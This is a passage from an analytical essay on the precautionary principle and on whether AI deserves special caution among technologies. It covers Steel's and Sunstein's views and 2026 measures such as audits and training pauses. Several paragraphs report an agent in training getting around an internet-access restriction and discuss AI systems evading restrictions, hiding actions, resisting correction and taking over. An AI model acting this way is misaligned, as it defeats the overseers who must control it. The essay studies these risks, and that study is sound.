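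On this view, science and technology are excellent bets, and people should make many of them. Leaded petrol and thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused birth defects, were bad losses, but societies recovered and could bet again. A technology that could kill everyone risks a loss from which no recovery is possible, so good odds alone are not enough reason to go ahead.

Kelly's rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which suits a gambler who values each doubling equally, but one who values every dollar equally should stake everything on a favourable bet. The strict version of the argument also forbids too much. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no prize could justify any chance of ruin. Since our assessment of any technology could be wrong, some chance of ruin always remains, and the rule would have forbidden even the first vaccine.

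Developing AI may be a series of small bets that people can stop making if the results are bad. This argument holds if early failures are visible and survivable, but the two sides disagree about whether they would be. Refusing AI could be riskier than developing it if humanity needed it to prevent another catastrophe.

The gambling argument is most convincing when risks are repeated. A hundred independent 1% risks of ruin leave about a 37% chance of survival (0.99¹⁰⁰), although each might be worth taking for its benefits. A regulator who approves technologies one at a time could accept every one of these risks without noticing the total. The chance of survival is about 90% if each risk is 0.1%, and 99.99% if each is one in a million. Survival would be more likely than these figures if the risks had a common cause, so that they tended to be real or imaginary together.

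### The largest risk and the best use of effort

Dangers above the threshold still compete for money and skilled people, and the next dollar does not always do most good if it goes to the largest risk. Its effect also depends on *tractability*, which is how much of the risk additional work would remove, and *neglectedness*, which is how little other people are already doing. In this invented example, the smaller hazard is the better use of $1 billion:

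| Invented numbers | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Money already spent | $50 billion | $100 million |
| Share of the risk that the next $1 billion removes | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected loss avoided | $1 billion | $10 billion |

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the cheapest and most effective precautions first. It is not enough on its own to make a risk a priority, though. Governments neglect the danger of alien invasion, but there is little evidence of it and no obvious way to reduce it.

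The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending plausibly has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the spending would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. The estimate depends on both the probability of the catastrophe and the chance that money would prevent it. Someone who put the probability at 10% could still reject the estimate if she doubted that anyone knew how to spend the money well. She would have more reason to fund cheap research into what works than to fund a large programme.

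## Matching precautions to the risk

A government needs a probability of harm to compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss it prevents, but it often has to decide before anyone can supply one. Many treaties commit governments to the precautionary principle for such cases. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against possible serious or irreversible damage to the environment. The Wingspread Statement, which activists, scientists and officials drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity.

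### Why a strong rule forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the mild version of the principle, which he considers a truism, since people lock doors and buy smoke alarms without being certain of a burglary or a fire. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this rule forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each carries a risk.

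Nuclear power is one of his examples. A reactor accident could be catastrophic, so the strong rule seems to require a ban. But a country that closes its reactors may burn more coal, which adds to global warming, so the rule also forbids the ban. Closing half the reactors would carry some of each risk.

Precautions can also do harm by withholding benefits, as when slow drug approval keeps a useful medicine from patients. Their expense can do harm too, because poorer people tend to die younger. One estimate is that every $7.25 million of regulatory spending leads to one death. A stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. At that rate, the spending would have caused about 28 deaths. Sunstein stresses that economists dispute such estimates, but regulators who act on speculative evidence cannot ignore them.

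He thinks the strong rule seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. He gives five reasons why they do:

- *Loss aversion:* people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they worry more about new harms than about benefits they never receive.
- *A belief that nature is kind:* people suspect human inventions more than natural hazards.
- *Availability:* people fear what comes easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and give little thought to heat waves.
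- *Probability neglect:* people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is.
- *System neglect:* people look at one problem and miss the effects of the solution elsewhere.

System neglect best explains the nuclear case, because someone who thinks only about the reactor doesn't consider what will replace it. Sunstein also mentions the 400,000 people the Soviet Union relocated after the Chernobyl accident. It is unclear whether the move improved their health on balance, because relocation can cause anxiety, depression and suicide. Officials should have weighed those harms against the radiation that people avoided by moving.

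His argument works against the rule he describes, but few people may hold that rule. The economist Alan Randall, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the argument rests on the assumptions that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. If a rule applied only to severe and plausible harms, often only one of the two choices would risk such harms.

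### Steel's tripod and two constraints

Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that requiring more evidence of harm does not fully solve the problem, because the harms of a precaution may sometimes meet whatever standard is set. The principle then again recommends both for and against the precaution. Steel also rejects the suggestion that a precaution should be judged only by the danger it addresses. On that view, a surgeon deciding whether to give antibiotics before an operation would consider the risk of infection but not the risk of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving a plausible and significant harm out of the decision.

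His own solution starts from a template with three parts, which he calls the tripod:

1. A *harm condition* states how bad the possible outcome has to be.
2. A *knowledge condition* states how good the evidence has to be.
3. A *recommended precaution* states what to do if both conditions are met.

Each way of filling in the template gives a different version of the principle. One version would ban any activity that might cause irreversible harm. Another would require replacing an activity with a feasible alternative if there were some scientific evidence that the activity would cause such harm.

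Proportionality limits which versions of the precautionary principle a government may use. *Consistency* requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the first test. Steel's general rule against letting uncertainty paralyse a decision also applies, so nobody may delay by endlessly comparing costs.

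In practice, a government first chooses a safety target and treats failure to meet it as the harm. It then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition, or standard of evidence, that still gives a consistent rule. If a weak standard would rule out both the activity and the precaution against it, the government raises the standard until only one of them is ruled out.

A precautionary rule can support a carbon tax without also forbidding it. Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. The rule covers burning fossil fuels, because a much hotter climate could severely harm many millions of people. It would also forbid the tax if the tax could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Steel finds little basis for that fear, citing estimates that an effective tax would reduce world output by 1–3.5% by 2050. If the economy grew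 by 2% a year, a 3.5% loss would delay reaching a given level of output by less than two years. Efficiency then means choosing the cheapest policy that meets the climate target.

Steel mentions the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a possible case of failure. Suppose the rule is to prevent anything that some evidence suggests could cause mass death. A government might use it to justify attacking a state that could have weapons of mass destruction. But some evidence also suggests that an invasion could cause mass death, so the rule also forbids the attack. Demanding stronger evidence doesn't help. There is better evidence that wars kill large numbers of people than there was about the weapons, so any standard strict enough to permit the invasion would also remove the reason for it.

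The consistency test reduces the paralysis in Sunstein's example to a factual question about what would replace the reactors. A rule against plausible catastrophes can justify closing them if solar and wind power could replace them at a bearable cost, but not if coal would replace them. Stricter safety rules for existing reactors might pass the test in either case, and would cost less than closure.

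However, if the harm condition is a catastrophe, a precaution that does enormous damage short of a catastrophe is still consistent. Efficiency ranks it against other precautions but does not establish whether even the least burdensome one is worth adopting. If someone can estimate a probability, even roughly, the break-even threshold is a useful further check.

### Vague catastrophes and repeated caution

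Whether a precaution is consistent may depend on what people call a catastrophe. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson notes that Steel treats severe harm to millions of people as catastrophic, but not the loss of up to 3.5% of world output. Most readers would agree with both judgments, but Manson asks how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one in less obvious cases. Whether a carbon tax that cost 15% of world output counts as consistent would depend on the answer.

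A numerical threshold, such as the death of 10% of humanity, would make the test easier to apply. But the result would then depend on a somewhat arbitrary figure, and the regulator would still have to convert economic losses into deaths.

Manson also complains that Steel's principle counts the same danger two or three times. His example is genetically modified crops. If scientists, out of caution, triple their estimate of the harm, and regulators then require benefits three times the tripled estimate, the crops would need benefits nine times the scientists' original estimate of the harm, even though nobody decided on that ratio.

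The remedy is to add the caution once, openly. Scientists could report their best estimate and its uncertainty, and regulators could decide how large a safety margin to require. This would mean giving up part of Steel's proposal, since he thinks concern for health and the environment may legitimately influence how scientists weigh evidence.

The *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (Boyer, 2019) objects that Steel's historical argument supports only a rule about health and environmental catastrophes with a plausible mechanism, but he also applies the precautionary principle to a pre-emptive war and to riding a motorcycle without a helmet.

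### Whether the principle contradicts itself

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson offered a proof that no precautionary principle can serve as a rule for choosing between actions. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out and disputes the most powerful version of this proof. It combines four conditions:

- *Precaution:* if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and their chances are not negligible.
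- *The Archimedean condition:* if a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a slightly worse one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- *Dominance:* an option that turns out at least as well as another whatever happens never ranks below it.
- *Total order:* a person can rank all the options without going round in a circle.

Peterson showed that nobody can satisfy all four conditions. The conflict is easiest to see between the first two. One example is a pesticide that improves harvests but might kill a thousand people a year. The Archimedean condition implies that a somewhat lower chance of a good harvest can exactly offset a somewhat lower chance of the deaths, making two policies equally good. But if the difference in the chance of deaths is large enough to trigger the precautionary condition, the safer policy must be better. Peterson concluded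 that we should give up the precautionary condition.

The first of Boyer-Kassem's three replies is that the proof assumes people can list all the possible outcomes. Many supporters think the principle matters most when people cannot, as when refrigerator chemicals turned out to damage the ozone layer.

He also rejects the Archimedean condition, because it assumes that harvests can make up for deaths, which many supporters of precaution deny. This reply removes the contradiction, but anyone who uses the break-even formula already accepts such trades, because the formula measures money and lives on one scale. Someone who refuses all such trades cannot explain why a society should tolerate any appreciable risk of death for the sake of convenience.

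His third reply is the most convincing. Peterson's precautionary condition looks only at the *most likely* way in which each option could be fatal. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant, where a repair team can try action X or action Y. With invented probabilities, the choice might look like this:

| State of the plant | Probability | Action X | Action Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 40% | Leak repaired | Leak repaired |
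| Second state | 20% | Leak repaired | The team dies |
| Eight further states | about 5% each | The team dies | Leak repaired |

X kills the team with a probability of 40% and Y with a probability of 20%, so a careful person would choose Y. Peterson's condition favors X because it compares only the most likely fatal state for each action, which has a probability of 5% for X and 20% for Y. Grouping X's eight fatal states into one makes the condition favor Y, although nothing about the plant has changed.

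A condition that leads to this advice is a poor summary of what supporters of precaution believe, so deriving a contradiction from it does not refute them. But Boyer-Kassem has not shown that a better rule would be coherent. He only conjectures that a rule could be coherent if it accounted for the likelihood and severity of every fatal outcome.

### Making the developer prove safety

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) offers a different defence of strong precaution, based on laws that already work. He defines it as a presumption in favour of regulating serious threats, which the developer can overcome with evidence, and he thinks Sunstein attacks a caricature of it. American law bans the sale of every new drug until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe and effective, and similar rules cover pesticides. These rules have not paralysed anyone,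 and the American drug industry has been highly innovative.

Sachs contrasts these laws with the one for industrial chemicals, under which the government had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk". By the time he wrote, the government had restricted only five chemicals in 35 years. In 1991 a court struck down its ban on most uses of asbestos.

Under the presumption, legislators decide how much risk is acceptable, and the developer need not prove that there is none. Until the developer meets that standard, the default could be a warning, a limit on where the activity takes place or a partial prohibition instead of a full ban. Legislators could even require developers to prove that the benefits exceed the harms. Sachs concedes that the approach does not suit every danger.

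His examples show that a strong rule can be put into practice, which is a good answer to the claim that it is unworkable. They don't show that drug approval saves more lives than are lost to its delays. Drug companies can also test a medicine on a few thousand volunteers before millions take it. A trial to measure how often an AI system more capable than its operators escapes their control would itself risk an escape. A law that demanded proof of safety without naming the evidence that would count might amount to a ban that nobody had openly chosen.

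### The Commission's test

In February 2000 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, issued guidance on using the principle. Officials must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it. If the evidence remains inconclusive and the officials decide to act, their measures should be:

- proportional to the level of protection they have chosen
- free of discrimination between comparable cases
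- consistent with similar measures they have already taken
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting
- open to review as new evidence arrives
- clear about who must produce that evidence

According to the guidance, governments can rarely reduce a risk to zero. The fourth requirement, to consider whether a precaution's benefits justify its drawbacks, fills the gap in Steel's account. The second requirement is also useful in practice, since Sunstein notes that European farmers have invoked precaution to keep out American competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

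He finds the guidance mostly sensible but objects to its general preference for health over economic considerations, because a tiny improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense. He also suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might support only further research, stronger evidence might support disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence might support legal controls.

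Randall adds that people should require less evidence for a measure that is likely to produce more evidence. This is a good reason to prefer monitoring and staged trials early on, when governments know least.

### Mirror life

A precaution can be narrow and require little sacrifice if people agree on it before a technology exists. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. *Mirror life*, which nobody has made, would be an organism built from the opposite forms.

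In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. Some of them had previously hoped to create mirror organisms. The group argued that mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise and break down molecules partly by their shape. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect them either. If the bacteria found enough nutrients that have no handedness, they might spread through many ecosystems.

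The scientists asked that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not ask for a halt to work on individual mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce. Some of these molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

This precaution does well on Steel's tests. The harm would be catastrophic, and scientists can study parts of the proposed mechanism, for example by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. The rule is consistent because refraining from building the bacteria has no comparably plausible route to catastrophe. Strict containment would have interfered less with research, but the scientists who gave the warning did not trust even built-in biological safeguards. Little would be lost by holding off, because the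 technology seemed at least a decade away and most of the expected benefits came from the molecules rather than the bacteria.

In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror-life microbes. Scientists also met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop. The mirror-image ribosome is a difficult case. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror-image one could produce mirror-image drugs in quantity, but building it would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. Prohibiting only the finished organism would restrict less research, but it would leave anyone who ignored the limit closer to creating one.

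There is no convenient place to draw a line between safe and dangerous AI development. Companies already sell the technology, its benefits and dangers often come from the same abilities, and researchers disagree about which step would be dangerous.

### Precautions for AI in 2026

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. It bases this on the precautionary principle, the human right to life, and general agreement that the risk is not zero. The last premise adds little support, because the risk from almost any technology is not zero. Even if states have this obligation, it doesn't specify which measures they should take.

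The main measures of 2026 differ in how much evidence they need:

| Measure | What someone must know to justify it | Cost | Risk it may create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety plans and incidents | That serious harm is plausible | Staff time and some trade secrets | Attackers learn about weaknesses, or companies avoid looking for problems |
| Outside audits | That companies may miss or conceal problems | Auditors, secure access and some delay | False reassurance, or theft through the auditors' access |
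| A partial training pause | That a particular safeguard has failed or may soon fail | Delayed products and idle equipment | Less careful rivals catch up, or a company rushes to make up time |
| Tools to pace development | That abilities may grow faster than safeguards | Modest to build, potentially very large to use | Collusion, abuse of power or an advantage for those who stay out |

A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. On Sunstein's scale, moderate evidence is enough to justify these disclosure requirements, which also help produce more evidence. Disclosure passes the consistency test as long as companies can withhold details that would help an attacker, because it is hard to see how a published safety plan could plausibly lead to a global catastrophe.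 But a company that finds fewer problems has fewer to report, so the law works best alongside outside inspections.

On 29 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

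The July attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for the knowledge condition, since OpenAI noticed it late and METR's investigators had limited time and data. Ordinary security failures justify much of the measure's cost, so it seems proportionate even on low estimates of catastrophic risk. Its value depends on the auditors' independence and access. Sachs warns that an underfunded or understaffed review may be only a "fig leaf", citing the lax oversight before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

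OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access.

Justifying these pauses takes more evidence than a general worry about AI, and OpenAI had that evidence from its own incidents. A two-week pause at one firm gives rivals little time to overtake it, so it is consistent with a rule against catastrophic loss of control. It also delays less work than stopping all development. The efficiency of the September pause is harder to assess because it covered some evaluations as well as training, and so may have delayed tests that could help explain the failure. OpenAI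 said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It could more easily meet the Commission's requirement of review if it published the conditions for resuming and let an outsider check them.

Amodei also called for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and for governments to cooperate worldwide. They would need ways to measure how fast AI is improving, verify how much computing power each developer uses for training, and slow all developers down together. Using these tools for long could do serious harm, since it would delay the technology's benefits.

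The main difficulty is applying a precautionary rule consistently. Suppose the rule is to prevent any plausible route to losing control of advanced AI. If only the careful developers slow down, a careless one may take the lead, which is also a plausible route to losing control. The rule then forbids the slowdown it was meant to justify. If every leading developer slows down and others can verify it, that route is mostly closed, and the rule can allow the slowdown.

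Building these tools can also be justified on much weaker evidence of danger than using them. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is improbable can still support research into verification in case she is wrong. But a system for halting training could let a government suppress competitors or favour particular companies. Publishing the criteria for a slowdown in advance, and requiring it to end unless new evidence supports an extension, would reduce this risk with few drawbacks.

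## Whether the danger of every technology undercuts concern about AI

Audits, disclosure rules and training pauses all single AI out. People who raise the everything-is-dangerous objection think that nobody has given a good reason for doing so. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any technology could cause a catastrophe.
2. People are right not to give most technologies priority caution.
3. The arguments for caution about AI would apply just as well to those other technologies.
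4. Therefore people should not give AI priority caution.

The conclusion follows if like cases deserve like treatment. Few people dispute the first two premises, so most of the disagreement is about premise 3. Critics of concern about AI argue in three ways:

- *The arguments are too general.* They would condemn electricity or the corporation along with AI.
- *The fear is ordinary fear of change.* People think AI is different because it is new and strange, and not because they have found a difference that matters.
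- *Attention is scarce.* Worrying about extinction takes time and money away from harms that are better established.

The argument from scarce attention does not need premise 3, so showing that AI is special would not be enough to answer it.

### Replacing AI with something else

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks extinction through AI is a reasonable worry but sees many gaps in the argument for it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she sets out that argument in three steps. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, the systems will probably pursue goals. Second, those goals will probably lead to a future about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Third, enough such systems could take control of the future from people, either suddenly or by gradually gaining resources.

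She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals society would want. A company that cared only about revenue might do well for a time and then use its influence in ways that blatantly harmed people. Large companies can also do things that no individual could. Yet hardly anyone expects corporations to end humanity, so the argument must be missing something.

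A defender can reply that corporations can be reined in by the people who make them up, or that corporations are not intelligent or single-minded enough to take over. Grace's point is that the argument about AI then has to include these differences. The first seems the most important, because directors who ordered something monstrous would need employees to carry it out, and the employees could refuse, resign or call a journalist. With this premise added, the argument no longer covers ordinary corporations, though it would cover a company staffed mostly by AI systems.

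*Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (AI Impacts, 2021) sets out a vaguer argument, that AI will probably change the world more than other developments do, so it is more likely to alter humanity's long-term course and is especially worth trying to influence. But Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, note that having an electricity supply also has enormous effects on the world, and nobody thinks that power companies threaten human survival for that reason. The size of the effect also depends on what counts as one development. "AI" covers many technologies, as "electricity" does, while a single improvement to an algorithm may change very little.

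The argument from large effects shows only that AI deserves attention, as electricity did in 1880. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whose version of the argument AI Impacts discusses, points out that even this conclusion requires a feasible way to influence AI's long-term effects. People living through the industrial revolution may not have had a feasible way to influence its long-term effects.

Grace and Young list ten arguments in all. The table shows whether each would apply unchanged to something else. Several of the comparisons are theirs.

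| Argument | Comparison | Applies unchanged? | What could be specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with ours | Corporations | Partly | No human staff who can refuse |
| AI will dominate people as people dominate other species | No existing technology | No | Better thinking and coordination than ours |
| People will leave most decisions to AI because it makes them better | Software that already outperforms people | Partly | AI could also make the decisions about its own supervision |
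| Events will move too fast for people to steer | Automated share trading | Partly | AI could speed up many fields at once |
| AI will let some people impose a future that others would hate | Anything that gives people power | Yes | Nothing |
| AI will help people develop and obtain catastrophic weapons | Scientific education | Partly | How far AI reduces the skill and time required |
| Nobody understands how powerful AI systems work | Crops and animals that people bred without knowing genetics | Partly | Ignorance matters more if the system can plan |
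| AI will intensify harmful competition | Any technology that gives its owner an advantage | Yes | Nothing |
| AI will have very large effects | Electricity | Yes | Nothing |
| Experts think AI could cause extinction | Engineered pathogens | Partly | The size of the estimates, if the experts can forecast such events |

The three arguments marked "yes" may have true premises, but they give no reason to be more careful with AI than with electricity. The arguments about conflicting goals and about a second species best distinguish AI from other technologies, because both depend on a system that pursues its own goals and can outdo the people who try to stop it.

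An argument can be specific to AI and still be weak. Greater intelligence does not always bring dominance, and Grace doubts that a system somewhat cleverer than a person could take over. Societies accumulate knowledge, so an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, while a Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. Building the atomic bomb took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. On her account, the danger depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total, how much of it serves their own goals, and what rights and resources people allow them, and these questions do not arise for electricity.

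Advocates of caution sometimes distinguish AI from other technologies in ways that have little to do with danger. *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), a briefing from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons because AI has many uses and involves many more private companies. Those differences make AI harder to regulate, but they don't show that it is dangerous, since spreadsheets also have many uses and come from private companies.

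### Reassurance that would cover anything

Critics' arguments have to pass the same test. The claim that people always fear new technology and it always turns out well would also apply to a virus that researchers had made more contagious, where few people would find it reassuring. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one," but governments could have followed the same advice about nuclear weapons and instead built thousands of them.

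Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find a similar fault in what they call the *argument from human frailty*. Some critics think AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, malice or believing the hype. On this view, societies could remove the danger by correcting those failings, without studying *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. But if every accident counts as a human failing when traced back far enough, the claim is true of all technologies and we learn nothing about AI from it. If only some accidents count, critics have to show that losing control of a superintelligence would count.

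Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and, as the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) quotes them, object to visions that treat it as "akin to a separate species". They do not argue that AI will be safe because electricity was. In a later guide to their position, published on AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so people have many chances to intervene between a technical advance and its effects on society. They add that many of the limits on AI's power, such as regulation, are outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also think that people can control AI without first giving it human values, and that controlling it this way does not look particularly hard.

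Evidence could count against these claims. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves.

Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, so the median outcome in that forecast was also no AI catastrophe this century. AI can be normal in the most likely future and still deserve priority caution because of less likely ones.

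### Telling ordinary fear from warranted fear

The economist Robin Hanson (not the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson) gives the best account of concern about AI as fear of change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he starts from three assumptions:

- Human cultures can vary enormously.
- Over the past 100,000 years, they have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy.
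- That rate will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If Hanson is right, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, with or without AI. They may also be more powerful than us while we are still alive. Hanson thinks that language models have given people an unusually clear view of how strange the future will be, and that people would have rejected most past changes too if they had seen them coming.

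He grants that a sudden AI takeover would differ from this future in three ways. The successors would be machines, the change would be faster, and a single dominant AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete people. He doubts that the first difference matters and finds such speed implausible. But the third matters a great deal, because losing influence to one's grandchildren is much better than being killed. Hanson replies that nobody can be sure of a peaceful retirement among human descendants either, if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now.

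In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge that fear of AIs is prejudice. On this reconstruction, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or to create a worthless future, but neither belief is true, so the extra fear is only partiality towards our own kind. Carlsmith observes that the argument depends on both beliefs being false. Anyone who calls the fear a prejudice must therefore first show that AIs would be no more dangerous than future humans.

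Both sides can offer psychological explanations for the other's view. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that explains its popularity, the essay could still be correct.

It is more useful to look for observations that would be likely if the fear were ordinary and unlikely if it were warranted, or the reverse:

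- *Attitudes to other technologies.* A general fear of change should extend to nuclear power and gene editing. One reader told Hanson that he and his friends welcome new technologies but think superhuman AI could end humanity. On the other hand, estimates for different hazards tended to rise together in the 2022 tournament.
- *The effect of knowledge.* In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay in the magazine Quillette, Hanson writes that our fears expand to fill the gaps in our knowledge. If so, people who know more about AI should fear it less. The AI experts' higher estimates in the tournament point the other way, but some of them may have entered the field because they were worried. Following the same people as they learned more would be a fairer test.
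- *The behaviour of AI systems.* If the fear is unwarranted, developers should find more capable systems no harder to correct, and better training should shrink the remaining faults. Grace thinks this is possible, since AI has learned what human faces look like with few gross errors and might learn human values equally well. If the fear is warranted, more capable systems should more often evade restrictions, hide what they have done or resist correction, and remedies that worked on weaker systems should stop working.

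Only the behaviour of the AI systems is evidence about the danger, since the other observations are about the people who fear it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved as we would expect if the fear were warranted. But a single incident, caused partly by faulty tasks, cannot show whether such behaviour becomes more common as systems improve.

### Whether concern about extinction crowds out other harms

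AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that Hanson also thinks AI risk occupies too many of the people who think seriously about the future. He argues that people should usually wait to work on a problem until it takes substantial form, because they will have more resources by then. He allows exceptions, such as problems that are much easier to influence early. AI would be an exception if its first serious failure left no chance to correct it.

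Critics who work on AI are often concerned about its present harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, accepts that AI could conceivably cause extinction and that some research on this is worthwhile, but opposes making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to focus on whatever others are focusing on. Meanwhile, AI already contributes to surveillance, manipulation and biased decisions. A rule against the open release of models might help contain a dangerous system, but it could also make models harder to inspect and help a few companies dominate the market.

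Richards and colleagues point out that governments spend relatively little on asteroids because an impact is improbable. The comparison is of limited help because nobody has a figure for AI comparable to the rate of asteroid strikes. Richards and colleagues also ask why people who find extinction through AI plausible don't want to stop all AI research or bomb data centres. But someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% can consistently support audits and oppose a ban, because a ban would sacrifice much more than audits would.

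The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms also appears in the *Nature* editorial that Price criticised. It is partly a claim about facts, and Swoboda and colleagues divide it into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for it. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

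Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, judging by internet searches, and organisations working on it continued to receive funding. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence mostly doesn't support the claim, although they accept that some trade-offs exist.

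Their evidence shows that attention to present harms did not collapse, but it cannot show how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. One author also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Even if public attention can grow, any given budget is limited. An auditor who spends a day testing whether a model can copy itself does not spend that day testing it for bias. To choose between them, someone has to estimate how much harm a day of each would prevent, and neither side has done this.

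Richards and colleagues also argue that extinction deserves lower priority because people would have many chances to prevent it. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and would continue to do so until mines, factories and shipping all ran by themselves. Each step towards that would be a *checkpoint* at which people could reconsider. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity in the meantime because it would need us, as we need the plants that produce oxygen. But people have cleared a great deal of forest despite needing plants, so this argument offers limited reassurance.

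Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after the arrival of a superintelligence would be of little use, because such a system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence, and Grace's doubts about how much power intelligence brings also apply to it. Swoboda and colleagues find earlier checkpoints more promising, but these would require people to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. They note that no leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

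OpenAI's late discovery of the July 2026 attack supports the doubts about recognising danger, but its two pauses later that year show that a company can stop without waiting for its rivals. A checkpoint can evidently work when the failure is visible and survivable and the pause is short.

### Turning the objection round

Someone who accepts that every technology could cause catastrophe could logically conclude either that AI needs no caution or that more technologies need it. For example, Grace shows that an argument about AI also covers corporations. A reader could decide from this that people worry too little about corporations, and Grace agrees that the argument points to real problems with them.

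Hanson thinks societies have instead restrained technology too much. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), also in Quillette, he writes that with less restraint on nuclear energy, genetic engineering and new financial assets, the world might have had a few more accidents but would be better off overall, with benefits such as flying cars. Leaded petrol and asbestos are evidence against his view, because restricting them earlier would have saved many lives at a modest cost.

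Even if Hanson is wrong, the reversal cannot set priorities. If governments examined every technology more closely, they would raise the default and still have to decide where to look first. Each position therefore needs a further premise:

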